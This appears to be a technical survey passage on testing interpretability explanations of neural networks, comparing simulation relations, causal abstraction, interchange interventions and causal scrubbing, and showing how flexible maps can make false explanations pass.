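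Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, test whether a model's behaviour is consistent with a known automaton, such as the rules of a game. They first show that the usual test, whether the model's next token is valid, can be almost useless. In one example, players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks a column at random makes a valid move in more than 99% of states, although it keeps no record of the board.

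A better test has to consider longer continuations. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about automata, any two states of a minimal automaton differ in at least one continuation that is valid from one and not from the other. The shortest such continuation may be many tokens long. Vafa and colleagues use this fact in two tests:

- **Compression:** if two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both.
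- **Distinction:** if two sequences lead to different states, the model should allow different continuations, and these should differ in the same places as in the automaton.

The random disc-dropping model recovers none of the continuations that distinguish one board from another, so it fails the distinction test completely.

In a deterministic automaton, two states are bisimilar exactly when they allow the same continuations. The tests therefore estimate whether pairing each sequence with its automaton state gives a bisimulation, without examining activations. Their results depend on which continuations the tester can try. *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026) makes this dependence explicit for observers with limited memory by merging all histories that no such observer could tell apart.

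Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, whose street map has 4,580 intersections. The models' next turns were valid almost 100% of the time, they usually found the shortest route, and their activations appeared to encode the taxi's current location. But the models did badly on the tests, and the street maps reconstructed from their outputs contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. When the researchers introduced detours, the models' route planning broke down.

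These results are evidence against the explanation that the models follow the real street map, even though one can apparently read a location from their activations. A failed test is strong evidence because it identifies continuations that the explanation gets wrong. Passing would have been weaker evidence for the explanation, since the tests use only outputs.

*Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) trained small transformers on three languages with known automata, then trained a classifier to read the automaton's state from the activations of all layers. On two of the languages, all of the transformers' predictions were valid. On the third, the best transformer reached 98.3%, and the states were mixed together in a two-dimensional projection of its activations. The experiment is close to a test of prefix equivalence, with the classifier as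 α and the automaton as the explanation. The result suggests that a network can predict nearly every token correctly without clearly representing the automaton's state.

### Approximate maps between transducers

Language models produce probabilities, so an explanation of one may need states with random outputs. A transducer receives an input at each step, then produces an output and moves to a next state according to fixed probabilities. Rosas and colleagues define a bisimulation for transducers that merges states without changing the transducer's behaviour. It merges states if they have the same output probabilities and the same probabilities of moving into each group of merged states.

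This doesn't always lead to the smallest possible transducer, and two transducers with the same behaviour may have no common simplification. But Rosas and colleagues prove that all predictive transducers with the same behaviour reduce to the same smallest one. A transducer is predictive if its states contain no information about the future beyond what the past inputs and outputs provide. If a researcher knew that a network's states were predictive, the network's behaviour would determine a unique smallest explanation of this type.

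*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows for error. Let φ map the states of a large transducer to those of a small one. For each state and input, the two routes around the commuting square now each give a probability distribution over outputs and next states. The map φ is an ε-homomorphism if these two distributions always differ by at most ε in the probability of any event, and if the large transducer's starting distribution, translated by φ, is equally close to the small one's.

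Here φ plays the role of α, and ε is the worst-case local error. If a second map simplifies the small transducer further, the errors add. Errors also add over time. The starting distribution and each of n steps contribute at most ε, so the probabilities of any outputs over n steps differ by at most (n + 1)ε. Cifuentes weights runs of length n by γⁿ, with γ below 1, so that long runs count for less. Adding up the weighted errors gives a total of at most

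ε/(1 − γ)².

For ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.1 on a scale that goes up to 9.

Without this weighting, a small ε guarantees little about long runs. Suppose one machine breaks down with probability 0.001 at each step and another never does. Their steps always match within 0.001, but over a long enough run the first machine is almost certain to break down. Cifuentes gives a similar example in which the two behaviours eventually differ by 1, the maximum, for every ε above zero.

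Cifuentes also shows that transducers that behave alike need not, in general, have similar states, and constructs a simple behaviour for which no transducer is a common simplification of all the others, even approximately. Predictive transducers that behave alike do have similar states, but only if their behaviours are close after every possible history, including very unlikely ones. If a rare history can lead to very different futures, two behaviours can be arbitrarily close overall while every map between their smallest predictive transducers has an error of at least 1/2. A test that averages over ordinary inputs could easily miss this difference.

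A more favourable result holds for linear transducers, whose states are vectors and whose steps are linear maps. If two such transducers are as small as possible and behave similarly enough, a linear map connects their states with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour. This may be relevant to neural networks because their activations are also vectors, although their steps are not linear.

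Cifuentes's results are theoretical, and nobody appears to have measured ε for a trained network and a transducer that explains it. Cifuentes cites earlier experiments that found the states of predictive transducers in transformers' activations. He suggests training networks on data from a known linear transducer and looking for that transducer inside them. If researchers also measured the error of each step, they would have a test of approximate simulation for an explanation with named states.

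### Comparing two networks without an explicit explanation

Testing a network's relation to an automaton or a transducer requires a candidate explanation. Sun and Toneva (ICLR 2026) propose a way to test whether two networks share an interpretation without writing that interpretation down. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

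To approximate this, they make variants of network A by altering components outside its circuit for the task. These variants should still use the same method as A. They then check whether A's hidden activations are closer to those of a variant or to those of network B, where two sets of activations are close if a linear map can accurately convert each into the other. They also do this with A and B exchanged. If the two networks use the same method, a network's own variant should be closer only about half the time. The resulting score, called congruity, is

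1 − |2p − 1|,

where p is the share of comparisons in which a network's own variant is closer. It is 1 if p is one half and 0 if the network's own variant is always closer.

| Comparison | Average congruity |
|---|---|
| Among four algorithms that detect permutations by sorting | 0.43 |
| Sorting algorithms against counting algorithms | 0.01 |
| Within the GPT-2 and Pythia model families, on the indirect-object task | 0.73 and 0.92 |
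| GPT-2 against Pythia, on the indirect-object task | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 naming parts of speech against GPT-2 predicting text | 0.48 |

The first two rows come from a test in which each transformer's algorithm was known. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that determine whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10, and produced 100 transformers for each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy alone would barely distinguish them. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm, intermediate between those with different sorting algorithms, and almost zero between those that sort and those that count.

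On the indirect-object task, the scores agree with earlier circuit studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one in Pythia models. Two of the smaller Pythia models were more similar to GPT-2 than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

The last row compares two tasks in the same network. The score of 0.48 is an average over all kinds of tokens. The score was higher when GPT-2 predicted closing brackets or the punctuation at the end of a sentence, which depend heavily on grammar, but no different from the average for articles and prepositions. These comparisons are easier to interpret than a single score because there is no obvious threshold above which two methods count as the same.

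Congruity could save researchers work. The results suggest, for example, that an explanation of how Pythia-160M solves the indirect-object task would also apply to Pythia-2.8B, which is more than 15 times as large. But a high congruity score does not pair the two networks' states or bound the error at any step, so researchers would still have to test the explanation on the larger model. An approximate simulation relation between the networks would have a precision, which researchers could add to the explanation's own to bound its error on the larger model.

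Sun and Toneva prove an upper bound on the distance between two interpretations. The bound depends on how similar the networks' activations are and on how much the implementations of each interpretation can differ from one another. Short programs that leave out most of a network's details are the easiest explanations to understand, but they have many different implementations, so the bound is weakest for them.

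## How the test compares with causal abstraction

Many interpretability researchers, including Sun and Toneva, judge explanations by causal abstraction. In the commuting-square test, the researcher only observes the network. Causal abstraction also requires the network and the explanation to still agree after the researcher overwrites part of the network's state and the corresponding part of the explanation's state.

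### Constructive causal abstraction

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from other variables, called its parents. An intervention fixes some variables at chosen values and leaves the functions of the others unchanged. Neural networks and short programs are both causal models, with activations as the network's variables and named intermediate values as the program's.

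Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give a series of increasingly strict definitions of when one causal model abstracts another. Interpretability researchers mostly start from the strictest, constructive abstraction. For a deterministic network, it amounts to this procedure:

1. Give each variable of the explanation its own group of activations. Groups cannot overlap, and some activations may belong to no group.
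2. For each group, choose a map from the group's values to the variable's values. Together these maps form α, which must reach every state of the explanation.
3. Choose an intervention that fixes one or more whole groups in the network, and use α to translate it into an intervention on the explanation.
4. Run both systems on the same input with these interventions, and translate the network's activations with α. Every variable must agree.
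5. Repeat this for every input and every such intervention.

A network rarely keeps each variable in its own set of neurons, so researchers often convert the activations to new coordinates with an invertible map, such as a rotation, and form the groups from those coordinates. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* calls the result a distributed abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to cover interventions on such coordinates.

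The definition rules out little unless it covers many interventions. Beckers and Halpern show this with two unrelated models, each with one fixed input. If the only permitted intervention is to do nothing, each model counts as an abstraction of the other under the loosest definition, because a map can send every state of one model to the single state that the other reaches.

In another of their examples, the variable X₂ copies X₁ in one model, while the two variables are independent in a second model. If every permitted intervention on the second model sets both variables to the same value, the models can't be told apart. The same problem arises with two neurons that always have equal activations. One may copy the other, or both may read the same input, and recordings of ordinary runs look the same either way. Changing one neuron's activation and checking whether the other's changes would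 distinguish these cases.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses constructive abstraction for the more general purpose of defining what it takes for a system to implement a computation. On this view, the system must pass through the right sequence of states, and interventions on it must also have the same effects, after translation, as interventions on the computation.

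### Swapping activations between inputs

Since activations are real numbers, nobody can try every intervention on a neural network. Researchers instead use interchange interventions, in which they run the network on a base input and replace some of its activations with those it produces on a source input.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates causal abstraction with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The proposed explanation first computes x + y and then adds z. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the network and the explanation both output 6. The researcher runs the network on the source input (4, 5, 6) and copies the activations proposed to encode x + y into the run on (1, 2, 3). In the explanation, the same swap replaces 1 + 2 = 3 with 4 + 5 = 9, so the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. The swap succeeds if the network also outputs 12.

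Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the explanation give the same output. If the base and source are always the same input, a swap changes nothing, and the score is how often the network and the explanation agree without any intervention.

The researcher doesn't need an explicit α for the intermediate variables, because running both systems on the same source input produces a matching pair of interventions. But without α, the researcher cannot compare intermediate variables after the swap, so the score covers only the final output. The replaceability axioms of Palumbo and colleagues have the same limitation, although their replacement activations come from the explanation, through γ.

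The number of possible swaps grows quickly. Geiger and colleagues (2025) build a network that receives two pairs of shapes and checks whether the pairs are either both equal or both unequal. Each of the four positions can hold any of three shapes, so there are 81 inputs. The explanation has one intermediate variable per pair, which records whether that pair is equal. Swapping one variable allows 81² = 6,561 combinations of a base and a source. Swapping both, each with its own source, allows 81³ = 531,441. The network passes every test, as its designers intended.

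Swapping several values at once can expose errors that single swaps miss. Suppose a network stores five copies of one bit and outputs the majority value. A false explanation might have the network output 1 only if at least four copies are 1. After any single swap, at least four copies still agree, so the two rules give the same output. But if all five copies are 1 and two are swapped to 0, the network still outputs 1, while the false rule gives 0.

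### Causal scrubbing

In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), the researcher instead makes only replacements that should have no effect if the explanation is right. In one example, the explanation is that component A checks whether the first number in the input is above 3, component B does the same for the second number, and component D combines the two results with "or". The explanation gives no role to the third number or component C, so C's activations can come from any input. On the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), A's check gives the same answer, so the researcher can exchange A's activations between the two runs.

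The full algorithm makes as many of these replacements as it can:

1. Pick a reference input at random and start from the network's output.
2. For each component that matters to the current one under the explanation, pick a random input on which the explanation's variable has the same value as on the reference input. Apply the procedure to that component, with the new input as the reference.
3. For the components that do not matter, use activations from a random input.
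4. Compute the output from these pieces and measure the network's performance.
5. Average over many reference inputs and compare the result with the network's ordinary average.

The test uses different inputs for different routes back from the output, so a single run can combine many inputs. It never changes the values of the explanation's variables, and it uses the explanation only to determine which inputs are interchangeable.

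Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. In the explanation, three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two check that the sequence has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one. The third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Scores were scaled so that 100% is the network's normal performance and 0% is its performance with shuffled labels. The scrubbed network scored 88% when the explanation also specified how the first two heads compute their check, 84% when it specified this for the third head instead, and 72% when it did so for all three. The most detailed version combined up to 51 inputs in one run.

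The researchers also tested an account of induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" predicts "B" after the next "A". A simple version of the account recovered only 35% of a two-layer model's performance. When they allowed information to flow along several more routes, the figure rose to 86%.

In a later review, one of the method's authors said that the method's main contribution was these negative results. The reviewer doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and recommended judging interpretability methods by how well they perform on practical tasks. Another commenter reported that an explanation of modular addition had done well on a similar test.

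### When the standards coincide

Causal abstraction involves interventions and the commuting-square test does not, but the two standards are equivalent under certain assumptions if the input includes the interventions.

The network's state between two steps consists of separate groups of activations, one for each variable in the explanation's state at that point, and possibly some activations that the explanation omits. If a later step needs an early value, the state carries that value along. The map α reads each variable from its own group.

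Now let both systems receive a label u at each step, just as the counter modulo 4 received a bit. The label specifies which values to overwrite after the step. The network's groups receive new activations, and the explanation's variables receive the translations of those activations under α. One possible label is "overwrite nothing". If Oᵤ stands for the overwriting in either system, the moves are

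xᵢ = Oᵤ(fᵢ(xᵢ₋₁)) and qᵢ = Oᵤ(gᵢ(qᵢ₋₁)).

Because each variable has its own group, overwriting a group and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then overwriting the variable.

Suppose that every single step commutes with α, so that α(fᵢ(x)) = gᵢ(α(x)) for every state x that can arise, including states that arise only after interventions. If the two systems match before step i, so that α(xᵢ₋₁) = qᵢ₋₁, then

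α(xᵢ) = α(Oᵤ(fᵢ(xᵢ₋₁))) = Oᵤ(α(fᵢ(xᵢ₋₁))) = Oᵤ(gᵢ(α(xᵢ₋₁))) = Oᵤ(gᵢ(qᵢ₋₁)) = qᵢ.

They therefore also match after step i. If they start from matching inputs, then by induction they match at every step under every series of interventions, as constructive abstraction requires.

Conversely, suppose the two systems agree under all interventions. Just before step i, we can set the groups that feed into it to any values in the network, and set their counterparts in the explanation to the translated values. The network then runs step i from a state x, and the explanation runs it from the translation α(x). Since the systems must still agree after the step, α(fᵢ(x)) = gᵢ(α(x)). This holds for any values we choose, so the step commutes for every setting of its parents.

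Exact constructive abstraction is therefore a bisimulation between two deterministic systems whose inputs include interventions. Nobody appears to have published the result in this form, but each half has a published counterpart. Prabhakar argues from single steps to whole networks in the same way, but without interventions. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) proves that constructive abstraction implies an invariance condition by fixing the parents of a group of variables. The condition requires low-level settings with the same translation to have effects with the same translation.

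The counting network illustrates the equivalence. Under the rounding used earlier for the four axioms, its output counts as 1 when s is between 0.5 and 1.5, which is also when s rounds to 1. Apart from ties in rounding, the second step commutes for every real number s, including values that no input produces. The first step commutes as long as x₃ stays between 0 and 1. The counting program therefore meets both standards.

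The equivalence depends on three assumptions that often fail in practice:

- **Every step commutes exactly.** If each step may be slightly off, the induction no longer gives agreement, and the accumulated error can become large.
- **The test covers all values of a step's parents.** A stepwise test on ordinary runs covers only combinations of values that some input produces.
- **Every variable of the explanation has a group and a map.** Without them, there is no square to check and no corresponding intervention on the network.

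Interchange interventions also relax the second assumption, though less than ordinary runs do. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the full definition of constructive abstraction from the input-restricted versions that researchers use. In the restricted versions, each replacement value must come from a real input, but one run can mix values from several inputs.

### Explanations that pass one test and fail another

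When these assumptions fail, each test accepts some explanations that another rejects. For example, the rival program for the counting network computes x₁ − x₂ and outputs its absolute value. The stepwise test rejects this program at the hidden step, but its interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. The network's output depends only on the hidden value s, so replacing s with its value from a source input makes the network give its output for that source. The rival does the same when its hidden value is replaced, so the two outputs agree after every swap.

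This exposes a gap in how Geiger and colleagues inferred constructive abstraction from success on every pair of inputs in 2021. In their 2025 paper, they note that two inputs can produce the same activations in the network but different values in the explanation, in which case the abstraction does not hold. A test that compares only outputs can miss this. More generally, it accepts invented intermediate steps that do not affect the output.

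The stepwise test can also accept a false explanation. To criticise probes, which are models trained to read information from activations, Geiger and colleagues construct a version of the adding network with three hidden units. The first holds x + y, the second holds x + y + z, and the third holds z. The network outputs the second unit. Suppose an explanation says that the network adds the first unit to the third. On every ordinary input, α can read x + y and z without error, and their sum equals the output, so the stepwise test finds no mismatch. But the network never performs that addition. If the first unit is given the value 9 from the input (4, 5, 6) during a run on (1, 2, 3), the output stays at 6, whereas the explanation predicts 12.

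Duplicate mechanisms produce a similar disagreement. Suppose a network computes a count in two places and outputs the average, but the explanation includes only one copy. On ordinary inputs the copies are equal, so the explanation predicts the output and every state it includes. If a researcher changes the included copy from 1 to 2, the explanation's output is 2 but the network's is 1.5.

Causal scrubbing has a different weakness. It can accept an explanation that attributes to units information they don't hold. In the simple adding network, one hidden unit holds x + y and another holds z. Suppose an explanation says that both units hold the entire input and that the final step adds the three digits in the first unit's copy. Under this explanation, two activations are interchangeable only if they come from identical inputs, so causal scrubbing replaces every activation with itself and the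 network keeps 100% of its performance. The stepwise test rejects the explanation because no α can recover x and y from their sum. An interchange intervention also shows that the explanation is wrong. If the first unit's value comes from (4, 5, 6) in a run on (1, 2, 3), the explanation predicts 15, but the network outputs 12.

| Explanation | Stepwise test on ordinary runs | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing | Full constructive abstraction |
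|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference instead of count | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Addition of two unused units | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| One of two duplicate counts | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Whole input in every hidden unit | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |

Causal scrubbing can also miss errors because it compares averages. For example, suppose a network outputs 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest, and the behaviour under study is its average output. An explanation on which the output does not depend on the input would pass, because scrubbing gives each input the output of a random other input, which changes half of the outputs but leaves the average at 0.5. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the original and scrubbed outputs for each input before averaging.

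Even when performance is measured by loss, a scrubbed network can perform better than the explanation warrants. Redwood Research points out that sampling two correlated terms separately reduces the variance of their sum. Suppose two components always make the same error, either +1 or −1 with equal probability. Their total error is +2 or −2, so the mean squared error is 4. If scrubbing draws the two errors from different inputs, they cancel half the time and the mean squared error falls to 2. An explanation that ignores the correlation can therefore lower the scrubbed network's loss below the real network's, and this can offset the effect of a real mistake elsewhere in the explanation.

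Other disagreements concern the size of an error. For example, a network might simulate a chaotic system with 64-bit numbers, while the explanation performs the same calculation with 32-bit numbers. If the values lie between 0 and 1, rounding to 32 bits introduces an error of up to about 3 × 10⁻⁸ at each step. If each step also doubles any existing difference, the accumulated error is at most about 0.0001 after 12 steps, but after 25 steps the bound reaches 1, the whole range of values.

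The test for locally consistent abstraction learns an α for each intermediate variable, checks each step separately and adds up the local errors. For the 32-bit copy, these errors sum to less than one millionth after 25 steps. The copy describes the network's method almost perfectly, but it would fail a test that compares final outputs, because nobody could use it to predict the result of a long run. A simulation test would show both facts if the researcher reported the local and accumulated errors separately.

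### What a simulation relation adds

In practice, the main advantage of the stepwise test is that it checks the intermediate states. The full definition of causal abstraction also compares every variable, but researchers using interchange interventions leave this out, only for convenience. They could add an explicit α, but they would then have to find or train a map for every variable. If the comparison failed, the map may be wrong rather than the explanation.

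Simulation relations also state how much error they allow. Causal scrubbing swaps activations between two inputs only if the explanation's variable has exactly the same value on both. If the variable is continuous, such as brightness, the algorithm cannot replace an activation from an input with a brightness of 0.50 with one from an input with a brightness of 0.51. Redwood Research lists this among the method's limitations, along with the difficulty of finding matching inputs at all. For example, a dataset may contain only one text with a particular name at a particular set of positions. A stepwise test needs no matching inputs, and a tolerance of 0.01 would treat the two brightness values as close enough.

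Causal abstraction also has graded versions. In their 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues define an approximate version in which the researcher chooses a measure of similarity between states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic, such as the mean, that combines the results. Interchange intervention accuracy is the special case that checks whether outputs are equal and takes the mean. The paper also cites a 2019 definition that takes the largest distance over all interventions. Applied to ordinary runs and intermediate states, this maximum would equal the precision of an approximate simulation relation. The framework can therefore express a worst-case stepwise error, although interchange intervention accuracy does not measure one.

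More fundamentally, a simulation relation allows an explanation to leave some things open. Suppose an explanation of a language model includes the step "copy one of the names mentioned earlier" without specifying which name. A simulation relation from the network to the explanation requires only that the name the network copies be one of those mentioned earlier. Constructive abstraction between deterministic, acyclic models requires a single value for each variable, so a researcher would have to specify how the name is chosen or drop the step.

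Geiger and colleagues describe abstract interpretation as a special case of constructive abstraction. That description fits analyses in which the square commutes exactly, such as finding the sign of a product. But when a sign analyser has to return "unknown", it guarantees only that the true sign is one of the possible signs. Simulation relations cover this weaker guarantee directly.

An explanation that allows more than one next state can also pass the test more easily. An explanation that permits every next state can simulate any network with the same observations. Researchers who use set-valued explanations would therefore have to report how many next states each step allows, as well as the error.

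### What causal abstraction adds

The stepwise test only observes ordinary runs, so it finds no error in the explanation of the adding network with two unused units, even though the explanation is wrong about how the network produces its output. Interventions provide evidence about which units the output depends on, which matters to anyone who wants to change the network. For example, a developer who edited the first unit to correct the network's sums would leave them unchanged.

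Some explanations fail only in states that the network never reaches by itself. Suppose a unit becomes active only when neurons A and B are both active, and no input in the domain activates both. An explanation that leaves out this unit still describes every run on the domain exactly. But an interchange intervention can take A's activation from one input and B's from another, which switches the unit on. If this changes the output, the explanation fails.

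Whether this failure counts against the explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to predict the network on the stated domain can ignore the unit, but it may matter a great deal to someone who expects new kinds of input or plans to modify the network. Sutter and colleagues treat a match under intervention as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. That requirement is reasonable for claims about how a network works, but stricter than necessary for predicting its behavior on a domain. Purpose also matters when a network has duplicate mechanisms, because describing one copy is enough for prediction, while an edit may have to change both.

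There are also interventions under which no useful explanation should have to hold. A comment on the blog post *Definitions of Causal Abstraction* gives the example of temperature, which summarises the motion of the molecules in a room. If someone froze half the room and burned the other half so that the average energy stayed the same, temperature would be a poor guide to what happens next, but it would still be a useful measure in general. The comment recommends putting a probability distribution over interventions so that contrived ones count for little.

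Redwood Research makes a related argument about components that supposedly do not matter. Replacing such a component's activations with enormous numbers would almost certainly break the network, but this would only refute the claim that the network never uses them. The usual claim is that the activations carry no information relevant to the task. Replacing them with activations from another, randomly chosen input tests this more directly. Each replacement is then a normal value for that component, even if the combination is unusual.

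The derivation above suggests a way to combine the strengths of both tests. The researcher takes the values that feed one step from different inputs, runs only that step, and compares the translated result with the result of the explanation's step. In the network with unused units, the first unit's value of 9 can come from (4, 5, 6) and the other two units' values of 6 and 3 from (1, 2, 3). The network's step then gives 6 and the explanation's gives 12, a local error of 6 that does not appear in ordinary runs. The check can use the same α, distance and tolerance as before.

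Stopping after one step keeps errors from compounding, but it doesn't show how later layers would process an unusual result. If the researcher runs the network to the end and applies α at every later step, the test comes closer to full constructive abstraction and also measures how far a small mismatch spreads after an intervention.

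## Relations that hold without explaining the network

An explanation can pass a simulation test for reasons that have little to do with how the network works. In its loosest form, the test accepts any program with the right outputs. Restricting how the program's states can be paired with the network's states excludes many of these programs, but some false explanations still pass, and some restrictions also exclude true explanations.

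### Why equal outputs are enough for a bisimulation

If a deterministic network and a deterministic explanation always give the same outputs, and only outputs are observed, then pairing the states they reach after the same number of steps on the same input gives a bisimulation. Each state has only one next state, so paired states always lead to paired states.

The proof works whatever the intermediate states contain. Consider a network that computes

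h₁ = relu(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = relu(x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂.

If the inputs are bits, y is their exclusive-or.

| Input | Hidden state (h₁, h₂) | Number of ones | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | (0, 0) | 2 | 0 |

The counting program from the earlier example has the same outputs as the network, so it qualifies as an explanation under the pairing, which pairs the hidden state (0, 0) with two counts, 0 and 2. But the network cannot be counting, because its hidden state is (0, 0) whether it has read zero ones or two.

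Requiring α to be a function rules out this case, because a function has to assign (0, 0) a single count. The best choice is 1, which is off by 1 on both 00 and 11, and that error is as large as the gap between neighbouring counts. The program that computes x₁ − x₂ and outputs its absolute value passes, because h₁ − h₂ always equals x₁ − x₂. In the counting network, the count passed and the difference failed. Under the stricter test, the two networks therefore have different explanations, even though they behave alike on bits.

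The requirement only helps if some inputs produce the same activations. Suppose we add 0.001·x₁ to h₁. The input 11 now produces (0.001, 0), which differs from the state for 00, so a function can compute the count from the activations. The outputs change by at most 0.001, and the counting program passes to within that amount, even though the network still works by taking differences.

Transformers tend to keep enough information in their activations to identify the input. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random initial weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations at every layer. α can then be a lookup table that maps each activation to the explanation's state on the input that produced it, so every explanation with the right outputs passes.

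One remedy is to limit how much α can magnify differences. In the example, α has to turn a difference of 0.001 into a difference of 2, a factor of 2,000. Sun and Toneva impose such a limit when they compare networks. They allow only linear maps between activations and abstract representations, and these maps may not enlarge a difference in either direction. Such a limit depends on the units of both systems, so the researcher has to fix those first.

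### Flexible maps and random networks

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* also proves a triviality result for causal abstraction, in the version where replacement activations come from real inputs. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all texts is.
- No layer gives two inputs the same activations.
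- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Each input produces a distinct activation, so a map can identify the input from its activation. The later layers can produce every output, so some activation will make them give whatever answer the algorithm predicts after a swap. Passing the stepwise test requires even less, because that test never writes anything back into the network.

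An existence theorem does not show that training can find such a map. The same paper therefore compares three ways of choosing the coordinates to swap between inputs. The simplest uses individual neurons, another rotates the activation vector, and the most flexible passes it through a reversible neural network, which can make complicated non-linear changes without losing information. The researchers fitted each map so that swaps had the effects the algorithm predicted, then measured interchange intervention accuracy on held-out data.

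In one task, a small network compared two pairs of vectors, as in the earlier example with shapes. Rotations matching the network to an algorithm that checks each pair separately became much less accurate in the third layer, while non-linear maps were nearly perfect in every layer. On an untrained network with random weights, the most flexible map still exceeded 80% accuracy.

The results on language models were more extreme. The researchers tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task, which only the two largest learned. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm with models of every size, and did so perfectly for models with random weights. A perfect score on an untrained model can't be evidence that the model learned the algorithm,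 so the fitted map must account for much of the alignment.

Flexible maps sometimes failed. Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained different names from the training sentences. In the task with two pairs, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map for an algorithm that first copies one of the input vectors. Further experiments suggested that the reversible network was too small to do better.

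A trained decoder used as α carries the same risk as these maps. Researchers can reduce the risk by testing the decoder on kinds of input it never saw in training, such as new names. They can also fit the same kind of decoder to an untrained network. If that decoder does equally well, the original decoder's success on the trained network is weak evidence for the explanation.

Another option is to allow only linear maps. An independent reason to prefer them is that a network's layers multiply activations by weights, so they can easily use information that is linearly readable. But some networks store information differently. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* cites small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. They stored each symbol as the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence as the vector's order of magnitude. Requiring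 α to be linear could therefore lead us to reject a true explanation of such a network. Allowing a broader class of maps reduces this risk but may admit false explanations. This is the dilemma in the earlier paper's title, and no general principle determines how broad the class should be.

### Linear maps that join unrelated directions

Even linear maps can make a false explanation pass an intervention test. Sutter and colleagues show this with an invented grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are".

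Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, g and n. The first, g, is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and no later layer uses it. The second, n, determines the verb, which is singular if n is below 0 and plural if n is above 0. All subjects in the test are singular, so n is always −1.

The researcher now describes the same state with the coordinates u = g and v = n − 2g, and swaps u between sentences. For "the man", u is −1 and v is 1. Setting u to 1, its value for "the woman", and keeping v fixed gives g = 1 and n = v + 2g = 3, so the verb becomes plural. Swapping gender appears to control the verb, but only because changing g while v is fixed also changes n.

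A rotation could not do this here, because it can add at most 1 to n, which brings n from −1 to the boundary at 0. But if g took the values −3 and 3, a rotation could add up to 3. Sutter and colleagues also prove a version of their result for rotations, under stricter assumptions. They call this kind of false variable a parasite feature, because it combines one direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output.

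Researchers found parasite features in real language models, using a rotation followed by a linear map on only two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, the map made the subject's gender control the verb's number. An ordinary run is enough to refute that rule, because a competent model continues "the woman next to the counter" with a singular verb.

Their other case, addition in a Llama model with eight billion parameters, is harder to dismiss because the explanation is plausible and gives the right outputs. When people add 27 and 64 by hand, they carry a one to the tens column. If the model does the same, replacing its carry with the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not reliably produce this effect, but the slightly more flexible map could.

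Several findings suggest that this carry variable is a parasite. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. The researchers could also use the carry to shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which no real carry would do. Deleting both dimensions from the layer reduced the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs left it at 99.12% on average. The small drop is not conclusive, because networks can compensate for deleted parts. The model may also represent a carry in a non-linear way that the map did not find.

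The stepwise test only reads activations, so it cannot create a false effect by changing them. The carry explanation can still pass if α reads the carry correctly and the outputs match, as happened with the adding network's unused units.

### Can a rock run a program?

Philosophers argued about unrestricted mappings before interpretability research began. On an early account of computation, a physical system runs a program if some mapping from its physical states to the program's states makes the transitions of the two match. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 objected that such mappings are too easy to find. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of different physical states. We can label the first "even", the second "odd", the third "odd" again, and so on, to match any run of the two-state parity machine.

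David Chalmers responded in the 1990s with a stricter account. It divides the program's state into several components and requires each to correspond to its own part of the physical system. The causal relations among the parts must also mirror those among the components. The labels on the rock fail this test because they group whole states of the rock rather than pick out separate parts that influence one another.

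Constructive causal abstraction has similar requirements, but the triviality theorem still applies if researchers may first re-describe the network's activations with any invertible map. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard call the theorem a stronger triviality argument than the older ones.

They nevertheless accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because a researcher can use a map of this kind to change each of the algorithm's variables in the network and predict the result. But they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour.

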